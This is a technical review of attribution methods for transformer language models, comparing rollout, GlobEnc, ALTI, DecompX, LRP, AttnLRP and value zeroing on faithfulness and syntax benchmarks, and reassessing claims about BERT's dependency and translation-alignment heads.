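B is the list of percentages, here 0, 5, 10, 20 and 50. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency count as signs of faithfulness. Removing 0 percent changes nothing, so with this list comprehensiveness can't exceed four sixths, or 0.67.

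The two measures can disagree when a text contains redundant evidence. If either "dreadful" or "awful" is enough for a negative rating, a method that identifies only one of them will score well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because the other word remains after the identified one is deleted.

Yelp and IMDB contain longer reviews, and in the agreement task the model chooses between a singular and a plural verb. The results for BERT were as follows, with comprehensiveness listed before sufficiency:

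| Method | Agreement | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.108 / 0.292 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.074 / 0.270 |
| GlobEnc | 0.251 / 0.178 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.174 / 0.125 |
| Length of the gradient | 0.284 / 0.145 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.204 / 0.076 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.315 / 0.171 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.223 / 0.084 |
| ALTI | 0.372 / 0.088 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.317 / 0.044 |

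ALTI came first and rollout last on every dataset, though rollout nearly matched the gradient on Yelp. Elsewhere, the paper gives ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp as 0.221, which would still be the best. ALTI also came first and rollout last on SST-2 with RoBERTa and with DistilBERT.

A further comparison tested the formula's use of direction separately from its use of the L1 norm to limit outlier components. On SST-2 with BERT, multiplying maps of Euclidean vector lengths gave a comprehensiveness of 0.134. Using Euclidean distance from the output instead raised it to 0.300, and switching to the L1 norm raised it to 0.317. With RoBERTa, the three figures were 0.168, 0.230 and 0.269. Direction therefore explains most of the improvement in BERT, and outlier components matter more in RoBERTa than in BERT.

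ALTI stops after the first normalization, where the length-based maps collapsed. Ferrando and colleagues tried adding the second normalization and found it made a negligible difference. The need to include both normalizations therefore seems to come from measuring by length, not from tracing contributions in general.

### Carrying the vectors to the classifier

GlobEnc and ALTI both reduce each term to a single number before moving to the next layer. Suppose a position takes (1, 0) from token A and (0, 1) from token B, and the next layer uses only the second component. Nothing from A gets any further, but multiplying the maps still attributes to A half of what that position passes on, because the two terms are equally long.

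Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by keeping the vectors. They write the vector at position i in any layer as a sum of parts, one for each input token k:

x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

The next attention block collects token k's parts from all positions, using the attention weights α^h_ij and each head's combined value and output matrix W^h:

part of token k in the attention output at i = Σ_h Σ_j α^h_ij x_(j←k) W^h

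The residual connection adds the part that was already at position i. The parts then pass through the normalizations, the feed-forward networks and the classifier, where they become one number per token and class. For each class, these numbers add up to the model's score. A token's number is positive if it raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

DecompX uses several approximations to trace contributions through the layers. Like GlobEnc and ALTI, it holds the attention weights and layer-normalization standard deviations at the values the network computed, so it doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. At each hidden unit of a feed-forward network, it divides the unit's output among the tokens in proportion to their contributions to its input, as integrated gradients does for a single unit.

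Biases don't belong to any token, so DecompX divides each bias among the tokens according to the size of the dot product between the bias and each token's part. Modarressi and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible. In their tests, leaving out the biases barely changed the rankings, but it shifted the zero point, which made the signs harder to interpret.

They replaced the highest-ranked tokens with [MASK] and measured the drop in the probability of the class that BERT-base had predicted. Averaged over the different shares of masked tokens, the drops were as follows (QNLI asks whether a sentence answers a question):

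| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward networks | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX outperformed the other methods by a wide margin on every dataset. Removing the classifier from DecompX reduced the score more than removing the feed-forward networks or the biases. A version without any of the three still did better than GlobEnc, so carrying vectors also helped by itself.

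GlobEnc scored slightly below gradient × input on all four datasets, which makes sense because the main evidence for GlobEnc was its agreement with gradient × input.

### What deletion tests reward

The two sets of deletion tests gave different results for ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues found that it beat every gradient method they tried, on every dataset. In the DecompX comparison, it beat both gradient methods on SST-2 and HateXplain but lost to both on MNLI and QNLI. The two teams used different datasets, shares of removed tokens and settings for integrated gradients. Also, one team deleted tokens while the other masked them. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

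Deletion can produce text the model never saw in training. Removing "not" from "not good" leaves an ordinary phrase with the opposite meaning, but removing half of a sentence may leave ungrammatical text. The probability may then drop because the input is strange rather than because it lacks the evidence the model relied on. Ferrando and colleagues cite work by Zaman and Belinkov suggesting that such tests favour methods that themselves perturb the input.

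Modarressi and colleagues used [MASK] to make the altered text resemble BERT's original training data. This helps only partly, because [MASK] replaced about 12 percent of tokens in that training, far fewer than in the harsher versions of these tests, and the classifier is then trained on complete sentences, without masks.

The tests also favor methods that account for which class the model predicted. Suppose the model predicts "positive", and "great" adds 3 to the score for that class, "dull" subtracts 2 and "fun" adds 1. A signed method removes "great" and "fun" first, leaving only evidence against the class, while an unsigned method removes "great" and "dull" first, leaving only evidence for it. DecompX has this advantage over GlobEnc and ALTI by design. The gradient methods lost it when the experimenters converted each gradient vector to a length, which discards the sign. Part of DecompX's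 lead may therefore come from how the gradient methods were set up, and a fairer comparison would include signed versions of them.

Integrated gradients is particularly easy to make look better or worse, because the user has to choose a starting input and a number of steps. Ferrando and colleagues started from repeated [MASK] vectors and took 100 steps, while the DecompX experiments used a step size of 0.1. Neither team had an independent way to find the best settings.

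Another test is whether a method gives similar explanations for models that behave alike. Ferrando and colleagues trained ten copies of BERT that differed only in their random starting points, then compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens between each pair of models. The overlap was greater for ALTI than for the gradient methods. Stability is desirable, but it can't establish faithfulness, because a method that always ranked the first token highest would be perfectly stable whatever the model did.

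### Working back from the prediction

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a 2015 method first applied to image classifiers, addresses the same problem by distributing the score for a class backwards through the network. If a unit's value of 5 is the sum of 2 from one input and 3 from another, the inputs receive 40 and 60 percent of the unit's credit. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ali and colleagues adapted LRP to transformers in 2022 by holding the attention weights and the standard deviations constant.

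DecompX makes the same two assumptions as LRP, and both methods credit each input to a hidden unit in proportion to its share of the unit's total. Apart from the biases, they should therefore give a token the same score for a class, because DecompX multiplies the same chain of fixed linear steps forwards that LRP multiplies backwards. The main comparison in *DecompX* doesn't include LRP, so it can't show that DecompX is better than LRP.

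For a text of 1,000 tokens and vectors of 768 numbers, DecompX has to carry 768 million numbers through each layer, because it keeps one vector for every pair of position and input token. These vectors show what every position contains in every layer. LRP needs one backward pass per class and explains one chosen output at a time.

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) drops the assumption that attention weights are constant. It splits the credit for each weighted vector equally between the attention weight and the value vector. The attention weight's half is then traced back through the softmax to the queries and keys, so a token can receive credit for directing attention to another token even if its own content never reaches the output.

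The softmax needs a special rule, because it produces equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, so some of its output belongs to no input. If s_i is the weight computed from score z_i, and R_i is the credit assigned to that weight, the score receives

z_i (R_i − s_i Σ_j R_j)

Suppose two scores are 2 and 0, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the first weight has all the credit, a total of 1. The first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives nothing. The remaining 0.76 goes to a hidden bias. Even less credit reaches the queries and keys when the softmax puts nearly all the weight on one score, because a small change in the scores then hardly alters the weights.

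Achtibat and colleagues report that AttnLRP was more faithful than the alternatives on LLaMA 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and image transformers. They criticize rollout because its maps are noisy, don't depend on the chosen output and, in images, show checkerboard patterns. GlobEnc and ALTI maps don't depend on the chosen output either.

### Tests with a known answer

Instead of deletion tests, researchers can use tasks where they know which input the model should use. For a verb that must agree with its subject, a good method should point to the subject. Arras and colleagues built such a test from about 29,000 natural sentences. They used each method to explain why the model preferred one verb form to the other, and counted only sentences where the model was right.

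Alongside LRP and AttnLRP, they tested ALTI-Logit, a 2023 extension of ALTI for decoders. It splits the score of a predicted word into contributions from each attention block and feed-forward network, then uses ALTI's maps to assign the attention contributions to input tokens. Contributions from feed-forward networks remain with their layers and never reach the tokens. The table gives the percentage of sentences in which a method's two highest-ranked tokens included the subject:

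| Method | BERT-base | GPT2-small | GPT2-XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| Size of the gradient | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input (signed) | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random scores | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

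No method won on every model. ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama. The plain gradient did as well as AttnLRP on BERT. Two of the researchers had also helped develop AttnLRP, so its losses on GPT-2 are more convincing than its wins elsewhere.

Arras and colleagues could not explain the differences between model families, but they noticed that ALTI-Logit assigned a lot of credit to Llama's start-of-text token as well as to the subject. An attention sink could push the subject out of the top two places, but GPT-2 has sinks too, so this is at most part of the explanation.

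The gradient's results weaken any test that uses gradients as the standard. Gradient size located the subject well in BERT but hardly better than chance in Llama, and signed gradient × input was close to chance on GPT2-small. GlobEnc's experiments used the length of gradient × input on encoders, so these results don't directly refute them. But a high correlation with gradients would be poor evidence for a method applied to a decoder.

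Tests with a known answer also have problems. An earlier benchmark counted the first subject in a sentence as correct, even when the verb belonged to another subject. Arras and colleagues found that correcting this raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT2-small from about 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where ranking the correct subject first scores 1 and ranking it second scores 0.5. The word a person would choose as evidence also may not be the one the model used. In a sentence that begins "These keys", a model could get the plural from "these", and a method that correctly reported this would score lower.

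Arras and colleagues left out rollout and plain ALTI because earlier studies had found them inferior to methods that divide up the prediction itself. Rollout is still a common baseline for images. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 methods on eight image models, including convolutional networks and several kinds of vision transformer (a transformer that treats patches of an image as tokens). Rollout's maps were consistently stable but poor at locating the object.

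That result comes from a single model, ViT-B/16. Rollout needs attention maps that run from a classification token to every patch, and the other six vision transformers in the study don't provide them. Some restrict attention to local windows, and others replace the softmax with a different calculation. AttnLRP was also limited to ViT-B/16 in this benchmark.

The stability is less impressive because rollout's rows become nearly identical in a deep network, so small changes to an image can't change the map much. Rollout's clearest success in prediction tests is still on Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer agreement model. On BERT-style classifiers it has usually done worse than gradients, and sometimes worse than raw attention.

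Nishankar and colleagues also found that the choice of measure could determine which method scored best. One family of methods scored highest when the target was a box drawn around the object, but testing against more exact outlines showed that much of this advantage came from the box test being too easy.

### Following the strongest routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, used ALTI's measure of closeness to find the heads that moved information in decoders, which a list of token scores doesn't show. Their algorithm starts at the vector that produces a prediction and scores everything that was added to form it: the residual, the feed-forward output, and each head's contribution from each position. It keeps the contributions above a chosen threshold, moves down to the vectors they came from, and repeats until it reaches the input. This produces a small graph of the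 network's most important connections.

The usual alternative is activation patching, in which an experimenter replaces an internal vector with one from a contrasting prompt and checks whether the prediction changes. Patching actually intervenes on the model, but it requires carefully matched prompts and a new run for each replacement. An automated patching method took 8 minutes to find the relevant connections for 50 examples, while tracing the routes took 5 seconds.

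Ferrando and Voita checked their graphs against two patching studies of GPT-2 small. In one task, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads that patching had identified, along with several others that were active for almost every sentence. These general-purpose heads disappeared when they subtracted the results for prompts with three different names. They included heads that attend to the previous token, which the model uses for both kinds of prompt.

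In the other task, the model has to complete a range of years with a later year. The original patching study used contrasting prompts in which the first year ended in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that nearly the same heads were important for these prompts, which is reasonable because the model still has to avoid 00. When the first year ended in 00, the heads that compare numbers became less important. They conclude that patching results can depend on which contrast the experimenter chooses. Their own subtraction also needs a contrast, so its results can depend on that choice too.

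On 1,000 web sentences, the importance of Llama 2-7B's heads and feed-forward networks varied with the type of token. Function words of the same type, such as prepositions, had similar routes, while nouns and verbs were harder to tell apart by their routes. The first piece of a word also had different routes from later pieces, so some heads seem to specialize in joining the pieces.

The algorithm is fast, but it measures how much a contribution resembles the next vector, not how much the prediction depends on it, so it may keep a connection that later layers don't use. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models, used routes together with patching and found that routes tend to pick out larger circuits with more general-purpose components. A head's presence in a route therefore doesn't show that it performs the specific task an analyst is studying.

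## What the corrections did to claims about syntactic and alignment heads

Clark and colleagues reported that a head in layer 8 of BERT links direct objects to their verbs. For each direct object, they looked at the attention weights the head used to update the object's position and checked whether the verb had the largest weight among the other words. This test measures only how the verb's weight ranked, not how much the verb contributed to the head's output or whether later layers used that contribution.

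*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), a study of how BERT-style models acquire syntax, describes the procedure. Because BERT splits some words into pieces, the test sums the attention weights going to a word's pieces and averages the weights coming from them. It then predicts that a word's partner is the other word with the largest weight to or from it. For each grammatical relation, it keeps only the most accurate head.

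Choosing the best of 144 heads could make a chance pattern look like a specialized head. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (2019) therefore repeated the test on a BERT with random parameters, and the trained models did substantially better on every type of relation. However, complete parse trees built from the attention weights did not correspond to informative parses. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that particular heads track particular relations.

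### Which corrections could change the ranking

Weighted norms can reverse the ranking if the verb's transformed vector is short. Suppose that when updating "house", the head gives "bought" a weight of 0.3 and "the" a weight of 0.1. The transformed vector for "the" would have to be more than three times as long as the one for "bought" to overtake it. In BERT-base, a vector one standard deviation above its head's average length is typically about 1.6 times as long as a vector one standard deviation below. The correction should therefore change close rankings much more often than clear ones.

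Common words tend to have shorter transformed vectors in BERT, so weighting attention by norm should usually favour "bought" over "the" as the partner of "house". The correction might even raise the accuracy of heads that point to content words, such as the direct-object head and the head that links determiners to nouns. Heads that point to prepositions or auxiliary verbs are more likely to lose accuracy. These predictions are based on averages over all heads, so an individual head may behave differently.

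The other corrections have less effect on the ranking. The residual connection adds only to a position's own term, which the test excludes. Layer normalization divides every term by the same standard deviation, although its learned scales could change a close ranking. Effective attention is normally identical to raw attention for inputs of up to 64 tokens, and few newspaper sentences are longer.

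A small head output doesn't change the ranking either. A head that gives [SEP] a weight of 0.9, the verb 0.06 and every other word less would still pass the test, because it ranks the verb first among the words. If [SEP]'s transformed vector is close to zero, this head adds very little to the object's position. That is evidence against the further claim that BERT relies on the head to connect objects with verbs.

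The mixing of words in deeper layers also affects the interpretation but not the score. By layer 8, the vector at "bought" contains information from other positions. The head reads from the verb's position, but an analyst needs separate evidence that it gets information about the verb there.

### Word alignment in a translation model

The clearest re-test comes from translation, where people can mark which source word each translated word corresponds to. A translation transformer has an encoder that reads the source sentence and a decoder that writes the translation. Some decoder heads attend to the encoder's output instead of to earlier words of the translation. When the decoder writes "student", one might expect these heads to attend to the German "Schüler". Earlier studies matched each translated word to the source word with the largest attention weight and obtained noisy alignments.

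Kobayashi and colleagues trained six-layer German–English models and fed them reference translations one word at a time. They matched each English word with a source word in two ways: by the largest attention weight, summed over a layer's heads, and by the length of the layer's summed weighted vectors. They then compared the matches with hand-made alignments using the alignment error rate (AER). Annotators mark some links as sure (S) and a larger set, which includes the sure ones, as possible (P). If A is the set of links that a method produces, then

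AER = 1 − ( |A ∩ S| + |A ∩ P| ) / ( |A| + |S| )

Suppose a method produces 10 links, of which 9 are possible and 7 of those are also sure, and the annotators marked 8 sure links in total. The error rate is 1 − (7 + 9)/(10 + 8), or about 11 percent, compared with 0 for a perfect method.

Each decoder step involves two English words, the one it has just received as input and the one it is about to output. In the team's example, the decoder receives "a" and has to output "student". Heads in early layers attend to "ein", which matches the input, while heads in later layers attend to "Schüler", which matches the output. The team therefore scored every layer in both settings, for models with four and eight heads per layer. The table gives average error rates over five training runs, in percent:

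| English word to match | Layers | Weights, 4 heads | Norms, 4 heads | Weights, 8 heads | Norms, 8 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Average | 68.4 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 63.2 |
| Output | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| Input | Average | 68.5 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 59.9 |
| Input | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 26.3 |

Using norms instead of weights reduced the error in every comparison. In the best layer, however, matching the input word instead of the output word helped more. With four heads, that change lowered the error from 47.7 to 29.8 percent using weights alone, while switching to norms and still matching the output word lowered it only to 41.4 percent. Much of the noise in earlier alignments may therefore have come from pairing the attention map with the wrong English word.

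Part of this gain may come from how the heads are evaluated. The input word always comes from the reference translation, but the model may be about to output a word that differs from the reference. If so, a head could attend to the right source word for the model's own choice and still be marked wrong. The team gives avoiding this problem as the main advantage of the input setting.

The best norm-based result falls between those of two established alignment programs, fast_align and GIZA++, which scored 28.4 and 21.0 percent on the same task. That is good for a model that wasn't trained to align words, and it suggests that positions in the encoder's output still largely represent their own words. Voita and colleagues' finding that translation encoders preserve most of a word's identity also suggests this.

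Norms help here for much the same reason as they do at [SEP], because they discount the heavily weighted end-of-sentence token. The team counted an English word matched to this token as unaligned, so a weight-based method can miss a correct link when the token has a higher weight than the right word. This can't happen in the dependency test, where the prediction is always another word. The improvement in alignment may therefore overstate how much norms would improve results for BERT's syntactic heads. Repeating the alignment comparison without the end-of-sentence token would show whether norms are also better than weights for picking the right match among real words.

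The experiment also gives mixed evidence on whether a large output identifies the heads that matter. In the input setting with four heads, the layer with the largest average weighted norm had an error of 25.0 percent, as good as the best layer, so an analyst could have found a layer that good without hand-made alignments. In the output setting, the same rule gave an error of 83.0 percent, much worse than the average layer. Picking the single head with the largest average norm was riskier even in the input setting, with errors of 23.6 to 25.7 percent in four training runs and 77.5 percent in the fifth.

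Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that translation models may rely on specific heads to align words. Heads with larger outputs tended to align input words better, with a rank correlation of −0.44 between output size and alignment error in one four-head model. But in the output setting, heads with larger outputs tended to align words worse, with a correlation of +0.56, which they left for future work to explain. Removing the heads with larger outputs and measuring the damage to the translation would be a more direct test of whether the model relies on them.

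### Value zeroing and grammatical agreement

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) brings the re-testing closer to syntax. It introduced value zeroing, which measures how much a layer's output at position i depends on token j. The procedure sets j's value vectors to zero in every head of the layer, keeps all queries, keys and attention weights as they were, and runs the rest of the layer again. The score is the cosine distance between the old and new output vectors:

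C_ij = 1 − cos( output at i, output at i with j's values set to zero )

Unlike a weighted norm, this score measures the change after the residual connection, both normalizations and the feed-forward network. Euclidean distance and rank correlation gave the same pattern of results as cosine distance.

The test sentences came from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that differ only in whether they are grammatical. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the model has to choose between "do" and "does", and only the cue word "pictures" determines which is correct. BERT chose correctly 96 percent of the time before training on the task and 99 percent afterwards. A good score for the [MASK] position should therefore emphasize the cue.

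Raw attention weights, averaged over heads, did worse than random scores at finding the cue. Weighted norms did much better, and value zeroing did better than the other attention-based and norm-based measures in every layer. RoBERTa and ELECTRA gave similar results. The comparison supports the basic correction, since accounting for vector lengths as well as weights was enough to identify the cue.

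Surprisingly, adding the residual connection and normalization to the norms made the cue seem almost irrelevant. This is probably because these scores include the [MASK] position itself, whose own term is usually much longer than the others, so it takes up most of the total and lowers the cue's rank. Value zeroing leaves the residual connection intact, so the position's own score doesn't include the residual. The cue's low scores don't show that the fuller decomposition is wrong, because it measures how much of a vector comes from each position, including its own, while the agreement test is about which other word matters most.

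Two further tests compared the scores with other evidence. For the first, a classifier tried to read off singular or plural from the vector at [MASK] in each layer, to see whether layers that draw more on the cue also encode number more clearly. The second used rollout's multiplication to combine the scores over all layers, and compared them with the drop in the correct answer's probability when the experimenters blanked out each input word. Each cell gives the rank correlation before and after training on the task:

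| Score | Agreement with number information, by layer | Agreement with blanking out words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.10 / 0.08 | −0.10 / −0.07 |
| Weighted norms | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.19 / 0.14 |
| Norms with residual | −0.35 / −0.24 | 0.03 / −0.05 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | 0.12 / 0.17 | −0.08 / −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 / −0.12 | −0.01 / −0.09 |
| ALTI | −0.01 / −0.12 | 0.17 / 0.19 |
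| Value zeroing | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.26 / 0.31 |

The attention-weights entry in the right-hand column is attention rollout, which has a slightly negative correlation with the blanking test. Rollout had matched a similar replacement test well on Abnar and Zuidema's six-layer agreement model, but that success did not carry over to BERT. Value zeroing had the highest correlation, though at 0.31 it is still weak. Value zeroing may also have an advantage here because, like the blanking test, it measures the effect of removing something.

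The correlations in the left-hand column are weaker evidence than they appear. Each covers only 12 layers, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 could easily be due to chance. Number information also tends to accumulate with depth, so any score that rises through the layers will correlate with it. Comparing each layer's score with the number information that layer adds would be more informative. After training on the task, number information jumped at layers 4 and 9, where value zeroing also showed greater use of the cue.

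### Speech, code and reading times

In the French speech recordings that Mohebbi and colleagues used, a word covers about 19 audio frames on average, and value zeroing has to zero all of them together. Encoder-only models relied on the spoken cue to choose between *livre* and *livres*. Whisper, which also has a decoder, relied mostly on the words the decoder had already generated. Silencing the cue in the audio barely changed Whisper's confidence, but blanking out the written cue in the decoder's input reduced it sharply.

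This result is more informative than an accuracy score for one head, because the measures identified a route and an intervention on the input then confirmed it. However, 720 of the 1,000 recordings paired a noun with its determiner, which usually comes just before it, and a measure that favoured nearby words would do well on such examples. Models with random parameters had low, uniform scores for the cue, so the pattern must come from training, but training could still have taught the model a general preference for the preceding word.

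Computer code offers another test because a program's grammar determines its syntax tree exactly. *What Do They Capture?* (2022) examined how well attention weights in code models line up with this tree. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, repeated the comparison on CodeBERT, a relative of RoBERTa trained on code, and added weighted norms. For each head, they took all pairs of tokens scoring above 0.3 and counted what share of the pairs had the same parent in the tree. The best head in each layer gave these results for Python:

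| Layer | Attention weights | Weighted norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 34.0% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 7 | 27.0% | 26.1% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

Norms did better than weights in most layers, sometimes by a wide margin. The result for layer 10 is unclear because the paper reports it twice, once with norms ahead (59.5 to 57) and once with weights ahead (67.8 to 66.6).

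The comparison's threshold is a more serious problem. The weights in a row sum to 1, so no more than three can exceed 0.3. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to run from 0 to 1 before applying the same threshold, which removes this limit. The two measures can therefore select very different numbers of pairs, and the share of correct pairs depends on how many a method selects. Taking the same number of top-scoring pairs from each map would separate the effects of vector length and rescaling. The study shows that the choice of measure can greatly change a syntactic score, but not how much of the change comes from the lengths.

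Human reading times provide less direct evidence. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested whether people slow down at words where GPT-2's attention is spread widely or shifts sharply from the previous word. They used the top layer of the smallest GPT-2 and computed each predictor from attention weights, weighted norms, and norms that include the residual connection and normalization. The reading data came from 181 people who read stories one word at a time and 10 people whose eye movements were tracked while they read newspaper text.

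Including norms generally improved the predictions. In the stories, the best measure of change in attention, which used the residual and normalization, predicted an extra 6.59 milliseconds of reading time per standard deviation. Surprisal, which measures how improbable a word is under GPT-2, predicted an extra 2.82. For the newspaper readers, surprisal predicted the larger increase, at 3.81 milliseconds compared with 1.05 for attention. Attention also shifted more at nouns that end a sentence's subject than at other nouns, which suggests some sensitivity to the boundary between subject and predicate.

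But the versions with and without norms correlated above 0.85 for most predictors. The significance tests compared the best predictors with a baseline that had no attention measure, so they don't establish that norms predict better than weights. The correction seems to make only a modest difference once an analyst combines the heads of a layer and reduces each map to a single number. This fits the expectation that vector lengths matter most in specific places, especially at delimiters, but it provides little evidence about which word an individual head tracks.

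### Where this leaves BERT's dependency heads

None of these experiments repeats Clark and colleagues' dependency test with weighted norms. Later studies still used raw weights. *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) counts a head's prediction as correct if the right token is among those with the largest weights, and *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) used the highest-weight test. Sun and Marasović found that effective attention moves weight from [SEP] towards nouns, pronouns and verbs, but they measured this at the [CLS] position, not between pairs of words. Arras and colleagues' 2025 agreement test covers Llama models, but it scores explanations of whole predictions and doesn't identify the heads responsible.

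The corrections qualified claims about syntax less directly than claims about delimiters. Large attention weights on [SEP] had suggested that it contributed a lot to BERT's attention output, and measuring the lengths of the vectors could show that it didn't. Ordinary words don't have [SEP]'s strong tendency to combine large weights with short vectors, so there is less reason to expect norms to change which word ranks highest in a head.

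The poor performance of raw weights on BLiMP doesn't contradict the dependency results either. That test averaged the weights over all twelve heads in a layer, which can hide a single head that reliably finds the right word, such as the direct-object head, particularly when other heads attend to [SEP].

To show that BERT uses this head for syntax, an experimenter would have to intervene on it. One way is to zero the verb's value vector in that head alone and check whether BERT's predictions at the object change in a way that depends on the verb. Repeating this with other words would show whether the verb has a special role. If the predictions changed only when the experimenter zeroed the verb's value vectors in several heads at once, the head would still track direct objects, but BERT would have other ways to get the same information.
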